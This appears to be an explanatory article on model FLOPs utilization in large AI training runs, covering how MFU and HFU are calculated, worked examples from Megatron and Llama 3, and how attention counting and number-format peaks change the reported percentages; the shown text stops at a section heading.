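# Model FLOPs Utilization: How Efficiently Large AI Training Runs Use Their Hardware

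## What does it mean that a training run uses 40 percent of its hardware?

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures how efficiently a computer system trains a neural network. It is the amount of arithmetic the network requires, as a percentage of what the system's chips could do in the same time at the top speed their maker specifies. Google researchers introduced the measure in 2022 in the paper on their language model PaLM (NVIDIA, 2026). When a developer says that a training run uses 40 percent of its hardware, the figure is usually an MFU.

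The 40 percent figure is calculated from FLOPs, or floating-point operations. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. The abbreviation is confusing because chip makers write "teraFLOPS" for a speed, a trillion operations per second, while researchers write "FLOPs" for a quantity. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses FLOPs for a count and FLOP/s for a rate.

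### Chips that multiply matrices

Developers train large models on accelerators, chips that do a narrow range of arithmetic very fast. The main examples are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, describes a TPU as a core specialized in matrix multiplication with a stack of fast memory attached. This description also roughly fits a modern GPU. NVIDIA's H100, announced in 2022, has 132 processing units, each of which combines general-purpose arithmetic circuits with four "Tensor Cores" that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. Pedersen and colleagues calculate that the Tensor Cores in one unit complete 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, while its general-purpose circuits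 complete 256 on 32-bit numbers. Software therefore cannot come near the chip's advertised speed when it does anything other than multiply matrices.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two of them, the chip pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. Two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices hold 2 million numbers in total, and multiplying them takes about 2 billion operations. Matrices ten times as wide and as tall hold a hundred times as many numbers but take a thousand times as many operations. Few algorithms have this property, and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives it as a large part of why designers favor networks that consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Fetching numbers from memory is slow compared with doing arithmetic on them. To keep its Tensor Cores busy, an H100 has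 to perform about 300 operations for every byte it fetches, and large matrix multiplications are among the few tasks that involve that much arithmetic per byte.

### What happens in a training step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. There are often hundreds of billions of them, most stored in large matrices. In the forward pass, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by one matrix after another, and predicts the next token. The backward pass starts from the error in that prediction and works through the layers in reverse to compute the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the error.

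Each parameter requires about two operations per token in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass requires about four, because each matrix is used in two more matrix multiplications, one to compute the gradients for its own parameters and one to pass the error back to the previous layer.

A batch is the set of tokens the model processes between two updates of its parameters. For instance, a batch of 512 text sequences with 4,096 tokens each contains about 2 million tokens. One training step is a forward and a backward pass over a batch, followed by the update. A training run is a very long series of these steps.

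Matrix multiplications account for nearly all of the arithmetic in these passes but much less of the time. NVIDIA cites 2021 measurements on BERT, an early Google language model, in which they made up 99.8 percent of the operations but only 61 percent of the running time. The remaining steps, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, involve little arithmetic but a lot of data movement. Matrix multiplication's share of the time varies with the model's design. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report on NVIDIA's training software, gives measurements of about 70 percent for Meta's Llama 3 405B and under 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a more fragmented structure. MFU usually counts only matrix multiplications, so a run that spends half its time on other steps cannot score above 50 percent, even if its matrix multiplications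 run at full speed.

### Splitting the work over many chips

No single chip can hold a large model during training. According to the same NVIDIA report, training Llama 3 405B takes about 12,900 gigabytes of memory. The parameters take up only 810 gigabytes, and the rest holds gradients, intermediate results and the running averages that the update rule keeps for each parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing all of this takes more than 160 of them.

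Engineers combine several ways of dividing a training run among chips. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch, then pool their gradients before the update. In tensor parallelism, a group of chips splits each large matrix, and each chip computes its own slice of the multiplication. In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip or group. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks ("experts"). Different chips hold different experts, and each token is sent to the chips that hold its experts.

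NVIDIA's *Parallelism Strategies Guide* recommends a layout for Llama 3.1 405B on 1,024 GPUs that combines several ways of splitting the work. The layout splits each matrix across eight GPUs, the layers into a pipeline of eight stages, and long texts into two parts. One copy of the model therefore occupies 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 GPUs, and eight copies run in parallel. The GPUs must exchange data and sometimes wait for one another, which is one reason large runs stay well below the speed on the data sheet.

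### Peak rates and number formats

A chip's peak rate is its number of processing units times the operations each performs per cycle times the number of cycles per second. For the H100, Pedersen and colleagues multiply 132 units by 4,096 operations and 1.83 billion cycles to get 989 trillion FLOP/s, which matches NVIDIA's published figure. The calculation assumes that every Tensor Core works in every cycle and that the clock always runs at its maximum speed.

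Real chips do not sustain their peak rate. An H100 slows its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits, and heavier workloads slow it more. When Pedersen and colleagues had one multiply very large matrices continuously, the clock averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second, about 74 percent of the maximum. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives a slightly higher usual limit for an H100, 80 to 85 percent of the claimed peak, and close to 95 percent for TPUs. On either estimate, an H100 run at 40 percent of peak achieves roughly half of what the chip can deliver in practice.

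The peak also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. BF16, for years the standard format for training, uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. A shorter format is less precise, but it takes less memory and lets the same chip do more operations per second. The table gives peaks in trillions of FLOP/s, from Pedersen and colleagues and from NVIDIA's description of its Blackwell chips.

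| Format | Bits per number | H100 | Blackwell GPU (GB200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 989 | 2,500 |
| FP8 | 8 | 1,979 | 5,000 |
| FP4 | 4 | not supported | 10,000 |

The doubling from row to row is a design choice and does not always hold. On Blackwell Ultra, the successor to the chip in the last column, NVIDIA raised the FP4 peak to 15,000 and left the FP8 peak unchanged. To remain accurate enough, NVIDIA's version of FP4 also uses a shared scaling factor for every block of 16 numbers, which the chip has to store and apply.

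A percentage of peak therefore means little unless the reader knows which peak was used. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 Blackwell GPUs that normally mixed all three formats but sometimes switched to BF16 alone for debugging. The run's speed hardly changed during the BF16 periods, but its reported MFU rose because it was calculated against a lower peak.

### The sum behind the percentage

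Suppose a training run on H100s uses BF16 and averages 400 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip. Each chip's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the run uses 400/989, or about 40 percent, of that peak. Useful operations are those required by one forward and one backward pass. If the software calculates something twice to save memory, the repetition does not count.

The same ratio applies to the number of tokens processed per second. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about six operations per parameter for each token, or about 420 billion operations per token. Each chip in this run therefore processes about 950 tokens per second, compared with about 2,350 at peak.

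When a training run uses 40 percent of its hardware, all of the chips are normally working on every step. The shortfall comes from moments, spread across the whole system, when the Tensor Cores wait for data, repeat earlier work, or go unused while slower circuits do the computing. A figure of 40 percent is within the 35 to 50 percent range that Pedersen and colleagues consider healthy, and Lockwood's short reference entry on MFU notes that Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1.

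NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's BF16 rate as 1,979 teraFLOPS, with an asterisk because that rate applies only with "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip part of the work when half the entries in a matrix are zero in a regular pattern. Lockwood points out in *peak FLOPS* that the chip does not really do twice as much math. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so dividing by 1,979 would wrongly give a utilization of 20 percent instead of 40.

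### Who needs the figure

Utilization matters to engineers because it determines how long training takes. *Performance metrics*, a page in the documentation for the open-source training program MaxText, gives training time as the total number of operations divided by the product of MFU, number of chips and peak rate per chip. A run at 25 percent MFU could therefore in theory go four times as fast, although no run reaches 100 percent. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, works through an example based on Llama 3 70B, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. On 18,823 TPUs with a peak of 459 trillion FLOP/s each, training would take about 17 days at 50 percent utilization and 21 days at 40 percent.

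Buyers of computing time pay for those extra days. In the example, the drop from 50 to 40 percent utilization increases the run from 7.6 million to 9.5 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that adds almost $4 million to the cost of the same model. Companies that own their chips also lose this money, but less visibly. Pedersen and colleagues estimate that each percentage point is worth millions of dollars across a large fleet.

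Outsiders can use utilization to estimate how much computation went into a model. Many developers no longer disclose that total, but the number of chips and the length of the run sometimes become known. An analyst can multiply the two by the chip's peak rate and an assumed utilization. The estimate is proportional to the assumed utilization, so any percentage error in one produces the same percentage error in the other. For 10,000 H100s running in BF16 for 90 days, assuming 40 percent gives about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, while 30 percent gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 50 percent gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.

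### "GPU utilization" is something else

Model FLOPs utilization is different from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display. NVIDIA's standard command-line tool reports GPU utilization as the percentage of time in which "one or more kernels was executing", as PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization* documentation puts it. A kernel is a piece of program code that runs on the GPU, and each sample covers a second or less. A kernel that occupies a single processing unit makes the whole chip count as busy, as SemiAnalysis' *GPU utilization* glossary entry explains, even though the other 131 units on an H100 would be idle. A kernel that only moves data between chips also counts, although it may do no arithmetic.

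A high reading is therefore weak evidence of efficiency. Trainy, a GPU infrastructure company, described a training job that used about 20 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum while the monitor showed 100 percent. A low reading is more informative, since a chip that runs no kernels cannot be doing any training.

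## How are model and hardware FLOPs utilization calculated?

Before 2022, most reports on training efficiency gave hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), which counts every operation the chips execute. Software for large models often calculates intermediate results a second time to save memory. HFU includes both calculations, so it can rise without training getting any faster, as NVIDIA notes. Google's researchers proposed model FLOPs utilization (MFU) as an alternative that excludes the repeated calculations. MFU therefore "translates directly into end-to-end training speed", according to Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4*.

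### The two formulas

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) defines model FLOPs as the operations required for one training step (one forward and one backward pass), regardless of the software or hardware. It defines hardware FLOPs as the operations the chips actually perform in that step.

MFU = model FLOPs per step ÷ (step time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

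HFU = hardware FLOPs per step ÷ (step time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Engineers usually measure only the step time. They take the peak throughput from the chip's data sheet and calculate the number of operations from the model's dimensions.

Google originally expressed MFU in tokens, and the result is the same:

MFU = observed tokens per second ÷ maximum tokens per second

The maximum throughput, in tokens per second, is the combined peak FLOP/s of all the chips divided by the model FLOPs for one token. MaxText's documentation adds a third version of MFU, the shortest possible step time divided by the measured one. HFU has no equivalent versions. When engineers change how much computation the software repeats, both the hardware FLOPs and the step time change, so HFU does not track training speed.

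### Six operations per parameter

The count starts with a single matrix multiplication, C = AB, where A is an n × p matrix and B is a p × m matrix. Each of the n × m entries in C takes p multiplications and about p additions, so the whole multiplication takes about 2npm operations. In a language model, A holds one row of numbers for each of n tokens, and B holds p × m parameters. Dividing 2npm by the n tokens and the pm parameters gives about 2 operations per parameter per token in the forward pass.

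The two multiplications in the backward pass are just as large. They start from the gradient of the error with respect to C, which has the same shape as C. One multiplies A, with its rows and columns swapped, by this gradient, and the other multiplies the gradient by B, also swapped. Each takes another 2npm operations, as How To Scale Your Model derives from the chain rule of calculus. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token, which gives a widely used approximation:

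model FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the rule to compare models of very different sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, used it to estimate the computation needed to train GPT-3 and several other models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Both papers left out part of the arithmetic in a step called attention. The GPT-3 paper justified this by noting that attention typically accounted for less than 10 percent of the total in the models it analyzed.

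### Counting a whole transformer

A more exact count includes attention. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of many similar layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the attention block, three matrices turn each token's list of numbers into a "query", a "key" and a "value". The model compares every query with every key to set how much each token draws on the others, then mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix processes the result. The feed-forward block handles each token separately, using one matrix to make its list four times as long and another to shrink it back.

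Korthikanti and colleagues took their method of counting from an earlier paper on the same training software by Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). The formulas use these symbols:

- B is the number of text sequences in the batch.
- s is the length of each sequence in tokens.
- h is the hidden size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.
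- L is the number of layers.
- v is the vocabulary size, the number of different tokens the model can predict.

| Forward pass through one layer | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Making queries, keys and values | 3h² | 6Bsh² |
| Comparing queries with keys | none | 2Bs²h |
| Mixing the values | none | 2Bs²h |
| Fourth attention matrix | h² | 2Bsh² |
| Feed-forward block | 8h² | 16Bsh² |
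| Total | 12h² | 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h |

The batch contains B × s tokens, so 24Bsh² is 2 operations per token for each of the layer's 12h² parameters. The additional 4Bs²h operations arise because attention also multiplies tokens' lists of numbers by one another, which involves no parameters. This term grows with the square of the sequence length.

After the last layer, the output layer multiplies each token's list of h numbers by an h × v matrix to get a score for each of the v possible next tokens. This takes 2Bshv operations.

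The backward pass doubles each of these amounts, so the full step takes three times the forward count. For all L layers and the output layer, this comes to 72BLsh² + 12BLs²h + 6Bshv. Taking out the common factor gives the formula of Korthikanti and colleagues:

model FLOPs per step = 72BLsh² × (1 + s/6h + v/12hL)

The 1 in the brackets stands for the matrices inside the layers, s/6h for the comparing and mixing in attention, and v/12hL for the output layer. With a hidden size of 20,480, the attention term adds 1.7 percent for sequences of 2,048 tokens but would add 107 percent for sequences of 131,072 tokens. The 6-per-parameter rule would then leave out more than half of the arithmetic.

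The formula fits models built like GPT-3, but many newer models use three matrices in the feed-forward block instead of two. For a typical model of that kind, *How To Scale Your Model* gives s/8h instead of s/6h. Engineers also disagree about how to count attention. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a language model for code, counts half as many attention operations because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

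### A worked example with 530 billion parameters

Korthikanti and colleagues tested their software on a model with the dimensions of Megatron-Turing NLG, which has about 530 billion parameters. They used 280 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The GPUs held a single copy of the model, with each matrix split across eight GPUs and the layers split across 35 pipeline stages. The model had L = 105 layers, a hidden size of h = 20,480 and a vocabulary of v = 51,200 tokens. Each step processed a batch of B = 280 sequences of s = 2,048 tokens and took 37.83 seconds.

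The main term is 72 × 280 × 105 × 2,048 × 20,480², or about 1.818 × 10¹⁸ operations. The attention term s/6h is 0.0167 and the output term v/12hL is 0.0020, so the bracket, which adds both to 1, equals 1.0187. Multiplying the main term by the bracket gives 1.852 × 10¹⁸ model FLOPs per step.

Dividing by 37.83 seconds gives 4.896 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole system, or 174.9 trillion FLOP/s per chip. This is 56.0 percent of the 312 trillion FLOP/s peak, the MFU that Korthikanti and colleagues report.

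Dividing the tokens processed per second by the peak rate also gives 56.0 percent. Each batch contains 280 × 2,048 = 573,440 tokens, so the system processed about 15,160 tokens per second. At 3.23 trillion operations per token, the 280 chips could process about 27,050 tokens per second at peak. The simpler rule of 6 operations per parameter gives 55.1 percent because it leaves out the comparing and mixing in attention.

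### What recomputation adds

The backward pass needs many of the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. By Korthikanti and colleagues' formula, the layers of the 530-billion-parameter model produce about 430 gigabytes of activations for every sequence of 2,048 tokens, and the GPUs have to hold activations for many sequences at once.

Full recomputation avoids most of this storage. The chips keep only the input to each layer, about 9 gigabytes per sequence in this example, and run each layer's forward pass again when the backward pass reaches it. Selective recomputation, which Korthikanti and colleagues introduced, repeats only the part of attention that compares queries with keys and mixes the values. That part produces about 65 percent of the activations but takes very little arithmetic. The chips store the other activations,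 about 150 gigabytes.

The 37.83-second step used selective recomputation. To obtain its hardware FLOPs, Korthikanti and colleagues double the attention term:

hardware FLOPs per step = 72BLsh² × (1 + s/3h + v/12hL)

In the example, this gives 1.883 × 10¹⁸ operations and an HFU of 57.0 percent, which matches the published figure. The formula appears to overstate the repeated work slightly, because doubling the term adds 12Bs²h operations per layer, while the repeated multiplications take only 4Bs²h, as in the forward pass. With the smaller amount, HFU would be 56.4 percent.

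Korthikanti and colleagues also timed the same model with full recomputation, and each step took 49.05 seconds. The model FLOPs stay the same because the model and the batch are unchanged. The hardware FLOPs rise to 2.468 × 10¹⁸ because every layer now runs its forward pass twice. The table compares the two runs, with the figures for full recomputation calculated from the published step time and the formulas above.

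| | Selective recomputation | Full recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per step | 37.83 | 49.05 |
| Tokens per second | 15,160 | 11,690 |
| Model FLOPs per step | 1.85 × 10¹⁸ | 1.85 × 10¹⁸ |
| Hardware FLOPs per step | 1.88 × 10¹⁸ | 2.47 × 10¹⁸ |
| MFU | 56.0% | 43.2% |
| HFU | 57.0% | 57.6% |

The chips do arithmetic at almost the same rate in both runs, but with full recomputation a quarter of that arithmetic repeats earlier work, so training takes 30 percent longer. On these 280 GPUs, training on 300 billion tokens would take about 297 days instead of 229. HFU does not reflect the delay and is even slightly higher for the slower run.

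Recomputation explains only part of the difference, because the faster run also used sequence parallelism, which divides normalization and a few other steps among chips that would otherwise each do all of that work. In a separate test on a single layer, sequence parallelism alone reduced the time by about 3 percent.

The pattern was similar for all four model sizes that Korthikanti and colleagues tested. The last column of the table shows MFU with full recomputation, calculated from the step times using their formula.

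| Parameters | GPUs | Seconds per step, full | Seconds per step, selective | HFU, selective | MFU, selective | MFU, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 8 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 43.7% | 41.5% | 32% |
| 175 billion | 64 | 18.13 | 13.75 | 52.8% | 51.4% | 39% |
| 530 billion | 280 | 49.05 | 37.83 | 57.0% | 56.0% | 43% |
| 1 trillion | 512 | 94.42 | 71.49 | 57.0% | 56.3% | 43% |

Each of these tests used one copy of the model. When Korthikanti and colleagues trained eight copies of the 530-billion-parameter model in parallel on 2,240 GPUs, the step time rose to 39.15 seconds and MFU fell to 54.2 percent. The copies had to combine their gradients after every batch, and the software did not yet do this during the backward pass.

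### The factor of 4/3 and older figures

The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a normal training step is equivalent to three forward passes. Full recomputation adds a fourth, which makes hardware FLOPs 4/3 of model FLOPs, or 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The exact ratio is a little lower because the output layer's forward pass isn't repeated, but the difference is negligible in a large model.

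The extra time need not be exactly one third. In the test on a single layer of the 22-billion-parameter model, the forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass 11.9. Full recomputation lengthened the backward pass to 19.5 milliseconds, which made the whole step 39 percent longer. The backward pass does twice the arithmetic of the forward pass but took only about 1.5 times as long, because the software exchanged data between chips while it calculated gradients. Repeating the forward pass therefore added proportionally more time than operations.

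When a run uses full recomputation, analysts can convert its HFU to MFU by multiplying by 0.75. Narayanan and colleagues reported 43 to 52 percent of peak for models with 1.7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, counting the repeated forward pass. Google converted these figures to an MFU of 32 to 39 percent before comparing them with PaLM's 46 percent. Without the conversion, the best of the older runs would have looked more efficient than PaLM.

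The conversion works only if the run repeated the whole forward pass. For the run with selective recomputation, which had an HFU of 57.0 percent, it would give an MFU of 43 percent instead of the correct 56. Without any recomputation, MFU and HFU are equal.

The same factor matters when estimating how long a run will take. Narayanan and colleagues approximate training time as 8TP/nX, where T is the number of tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of chips and X the hardware FLOP/s that each chip achieves. For GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s at 140 trillion FLOP/s each, this gives 34 days. Using 6 instead of 8 with the same hardware rate would give 25 days, which is too low because the 140 trillion includes the repeated work.

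### Counting operations on the chip

Engineers can also measure hardware FLOPs directly with profiling tools, which count the operations in each piece of code that runs on a GPU. According to NVIDIA, these tools slow the program considerably, so engineers use them to tune individual runs and not for routine monitoring.

A measured FLOP count can exceed one calculated from a formula, even without recomputation. GPUs divide large matrices into tiles of fixed size. When a matrix doesn't fill its last tiles, the software pads them with zeros, which the chip also multiplies. Pedersen and colleagues measured this overhead on H100 and GB200 chips. For square matrices at least 4,096 wide whose width was a multiple of 128, the overhead averaged 2 to 3 percent and peaked at about 9 percent. For matrices narrower than 512, it could exceed 50 percent, but large models rarely use matrices that small.

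In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) looked for the same effect in training. They ran Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, on eight AMD MI300X GPUs and compared the number of operations the chips performed with the theoretical number. Padding made a visible difference in only one matrix multiplication, and only for the smallest batch.

### Time spent on other operations

MFU and HFU normally count only matrix multiplications. They leave out softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1; normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers; and the optimizer step, which updates the parameters at the end of each batch. The measured step time still includes the time spent on these operations.

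Leaving these operations out barely changes the count. The optimizer, for example, updates each parameter once per batch, not once per token. Even at 20 operations per parameter, updating 530 billion parameters would take about 10¹³ operations, compared with nearly 2 × 10¹⁸ for the forward and backward passes.

The effect on running time is much larger. The BERT measurements that NVIDIA cites come from *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained the large version of BERT on NVIDIA V100 GPUs, with batches of eight sequences of 512 tokens, and broke down the work in one of its layers when running in the PyTorch software library.

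| Type of operation | Share of operations | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Softmax and normalization | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Operations on individual numbers | 0.03% | 13.5% |

The last row includes adding constants and applying activation functions, which are simple formulas that change each number separately. With this breakdown, MFU could not exceed 61 percent.

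Ivanov and colleagues sped up training by rearranging how data is stored and by fusing operations, which lets the chip perform several in a row without writing the intermediate results to memory. Their version of BERT ran 1.19 times as fast as existing software. A speedup like this raises MFU by the same factor because the model FLOPs do not change.

More recent measurements show a similar gap between operations and time, despite changes in chips and software. Kurzynski and colleagues found that matrix multiplications took about 60 percent of the time in the forward and backward passes of Llama 3 8B. This figure leaves out attention, which also involves matrix multiplications, so the operations that MFU counts took somewhat more than 60 percent of the time. Their software fused few operations outside attention, and more fusion would have shortened the other steps.

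Softmax alone can take a substantial share of the running time. *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) timed a forward pass of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on an H100 with sequences of 8,192 tokens. Softmax accounted for 0.56 percent of the operations but 22 percent of the time. It requires exponentials, which GPUs calculate far more slowly than multiplications and additions: 512 times more slowly on NVIDIA's GB200.

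## Why can the same run be given different percentages?

Developers use the same formula for MFU but put different numbers into it. They can all time a training step and count the chips, but they disagree about how many operations the step requires and what top speed to assume for each chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the model's developer on the hardware it trained on, reports MFUs of both 43.73 percent and 38.94 percent for the same test. The training speed is the same in both, but the higher figure includes attention arithmetic that the lower one leaves out.

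### Full or causal attention

During training, a token must not use information from later tokens, because the model has to predict them. A causal mask prevents this by cancelling every pairing of a query with a later token's key. The first token in a sequence can attend only to itself and the last can attend to the whole sequence, so the average token attends to about half of it. A full count of attention includes all the pairs, while a causal count includes only the half or so that the mask leaves in place.

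DeepSeek's higher figure follows the counting method in Megatron, NVIDIA's training software. Its lower figure follows the method in FlashAttention, a widely used way to calculate attention in blocks that can skip the blocks the mask cancels. The causal count fits the definition of model FLOPs better, because cancelled pairs don't affect the model's output and so aren't required on any hardware. The main argument for the full count is that many older figures use it, but it also counts work that modern software skips.

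The difference depends on the sequence length, s. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and a hidden size, h, of 16,384, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In each layer, comparing queries with keys and mixing the values takes 12sh operations per token, counting both the forward and backward passes. Across all layers, this is 12 × 126 × 16,384 × s, or about 24.8 million × s, operations per token. The parameters require another 6 × 405 billion operations per token, regardless of sequence length. The table gives the totals in trillions.

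| Operations per token | 8,192-token sequences | 131,072-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| With causal attention | 2.53 | 4.05 |
| With full attention | 2.63 | 5.68 |
| Excess of full over causal | 4% | 40% |

Meta trained the model on 8,192-token sequences for most of the run and on 131,072-token sequences in a later stage. On 16,384 GPUs, it reported an MFU of 41 percent for the shorter sequences and 38 percent for the longer ones. Switching between causal and full attention counts would change the 41 percent by less than two percentage points. The same switch would raise the 38 percent to 53 percent if Meta counted causal attention, or lower it to 27 percent if Meta counted full attention.

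The two percentages are also a poor measure of how fast the model processed its training text, because each token takes much more arithmetic in a long sequence. Meta gives rates of 400 and 380 trillion FLOP/s for each GPU, which implies that the number of tokens processed per second fell by 41 percent with a causal count or 56 percent with a full one.

Attention makes up a larger share of the arithmetic in smaller models, so the choice between a full and a causal count has a larger effect at a given sequence length. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training with 4-bit numbers, counts 57.9 billion operations per token for a model with 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and sequences of 8,192 tokens. The published dimensions show that this total includes full attention. A causal count would be 51.5 billion. The full count is 12.5 percent higher, compared with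 4 percent for Llama 3 405B at the same sequence length. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software developed by AI, attention accounts for 18.8 percent of a causal count for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens, so counting attention in full would raise the total by 18.8 percent.

Training programs sometimes change how they count operations. MaxText used to count the operations for full attention and now counts half of them. According to its documentation, attention makes up about 10 percent of all operations for 8,000-token sequences and may reach about 90 percent at 128,000 tokens. At that share, the old formula gave almost twice the new total, so a developer who updated MaxText between two long-context runs would have seen MFU drop by nearly half with no change in training speed.

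### Documents, windows and other layers

Even a causal count can be too high if the run uses a document mask. Most documents are much shorter than the training sequences, so developers pack several into one sequence. A document mask stops tokens from attending to other documents in that sequence. Meta used one for Llama 3 and found that it made little difference in standard training but was important for very long sequences.

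*FlashMask-3* (2026), which presents software for attention with such masks, describes training a mixture-of-experts model on 128 H100s with sequences of 128,000 tokens. On the three datasets used, the masks left an average of 70, 80 and 86 percent of the attention grid empty. A causal count assumes that 50 percent is empty, so it would overstate the attention operations by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6. For Llama 3 405B at 131,072 tokens, a mask that left 80 percent of the grid empty would bring the total to 3.08 trillion operations per token, about a quarter less than the causal count in the table.

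The amount of work then depends on the data as well as the model. In the FlashMask-3 experiments, the fastest version of the software had about 15 percent higher throughput on the dataset with the emptiest grid than on the one with the fullest. A formula that ignores document boundaries would count this as an equal percentage rise in MFU, although the chips had less to calculate.

Some models use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of tokens just before it, so the number of attention operations grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of its square. In a sequence of 131,072 tokens, a window of 4,096 takes about one sixteenth of the operations in a causal count and one thirty-second of those in a full count. MaxText now has separate formulas for sliding windows and for chunked attention, which divides the text into sections.

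Hybrid models replace most attention layers with types that need less computation. A common replacement is the state-space layer, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation per token does not grow with the length of the text. *Marconi* (2024), a paper on running hybrid models efficiently, analyzes one with 7 billion parameters in which only 7.1 percent of the layers are attention. These attention layers require fewer operations than the state-space layers or the feed-forward blocks when the text is short, but they account for a significant share of the total when it is long. An accurate formula has to count each type of layer separately, because treating every layer as attention would greatly overstate the number of operations, and leaving attention out would understate it for long texts.

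### Which parameters to count

A mixture-of-experts model does arithmetic with only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reveals cost cutting methods for V3 large model training* (2025). In the test behind DeepSeek's two MFU figures, 2,048 GPUs processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second each. Counting six operations per active parameter for each token gives 342 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Using the total number of parameters instead would give about 6,200 trillion, more than six times the chip's peak.

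An error of that size is easy to catch because no run can exceed 100 percent of the correct peak. Smaller discrepancies come from how embeddings are counted. A model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in an input table. The table may hold hundreds of millions of parameters, but looking up an entry involves no multiplication. The output layer has a matrix of the same size, which the model does multiply by. A careful count therefore includes the output layer and leaves out the input table.

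Many quick estimates multiply the model's full parameter count by six, which includes the input table. For Llama 3 405B, that table contains about 2.1 billion parameters and adds 0.5 percent to the estimate. For the model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, which has about 8 billion parameters, the table contains 525 million and would add about 5 percent. That paper leaves it out, following the formula in TorchTitan, an open-source training program.

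Standard formulas can also get the sizes of a model's matrices wrong. The formula from Korthikanti and colleagues assumes 12h² parameters in each layer, as in GPT-3. Llama 3 405B divides its queries into 128 groups, called heads, that share eight sets of keys and values. This makes the key and value matrices one sixteenth of the size that the formula assumes. However, its feed-forward block has three matrices instead of two and is larger than the formula assumes. The two differences almost cancel out. Each layer has 11.875h² parameters, so the formula is about 1 percent too high. The error may be larger for other models. *ForgeTrain* avoids the problem by adding up the operations in each matrix multiplication.

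### The peak for the number format

The choice of peak can change the result more than any of these counting decisions. DeepSeek trained V3 with a mixture of FP8 and more precise formats but calculated its MFU from the BF16 peak. Its GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The published percentages imply a BF16 peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, the same as the H100's. The H100's FP8 peak is twice as high, so using it would halve the MFU.

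The table shows the different percentages the same DeepSeek-V3 run could be given. In the BF16 column, the two figures that include attention are DeepSeek's own, rounded. The others are calculated from the published throughput.

| Operations counted | BF16 peak | FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| With causal attention | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| With full attention | 43.7% | 21.8% |

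Using the BF16 peak to calculate MFU for an FP8 run lets developers compare training speed consistently across formats. If a developer switches from BF16 to FP8 and training speeds up by 20 percent, MFU also rises by 20 percent, because the denominator has not changed. However, MFU then no longer gives the share of the chips' capacity in use, and it could in principle exceed 100 percent.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* calls its measure "BF16 MFU". The paper defines this as effective training throughput and warns that it does not measure how busy the Tensor Cores are with FP4 work. A Blackwell GPU's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, so a run entirely in FP4 could theoretically reach a BF16 MFU of 400 percent.

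### An effective peak for mixed formats

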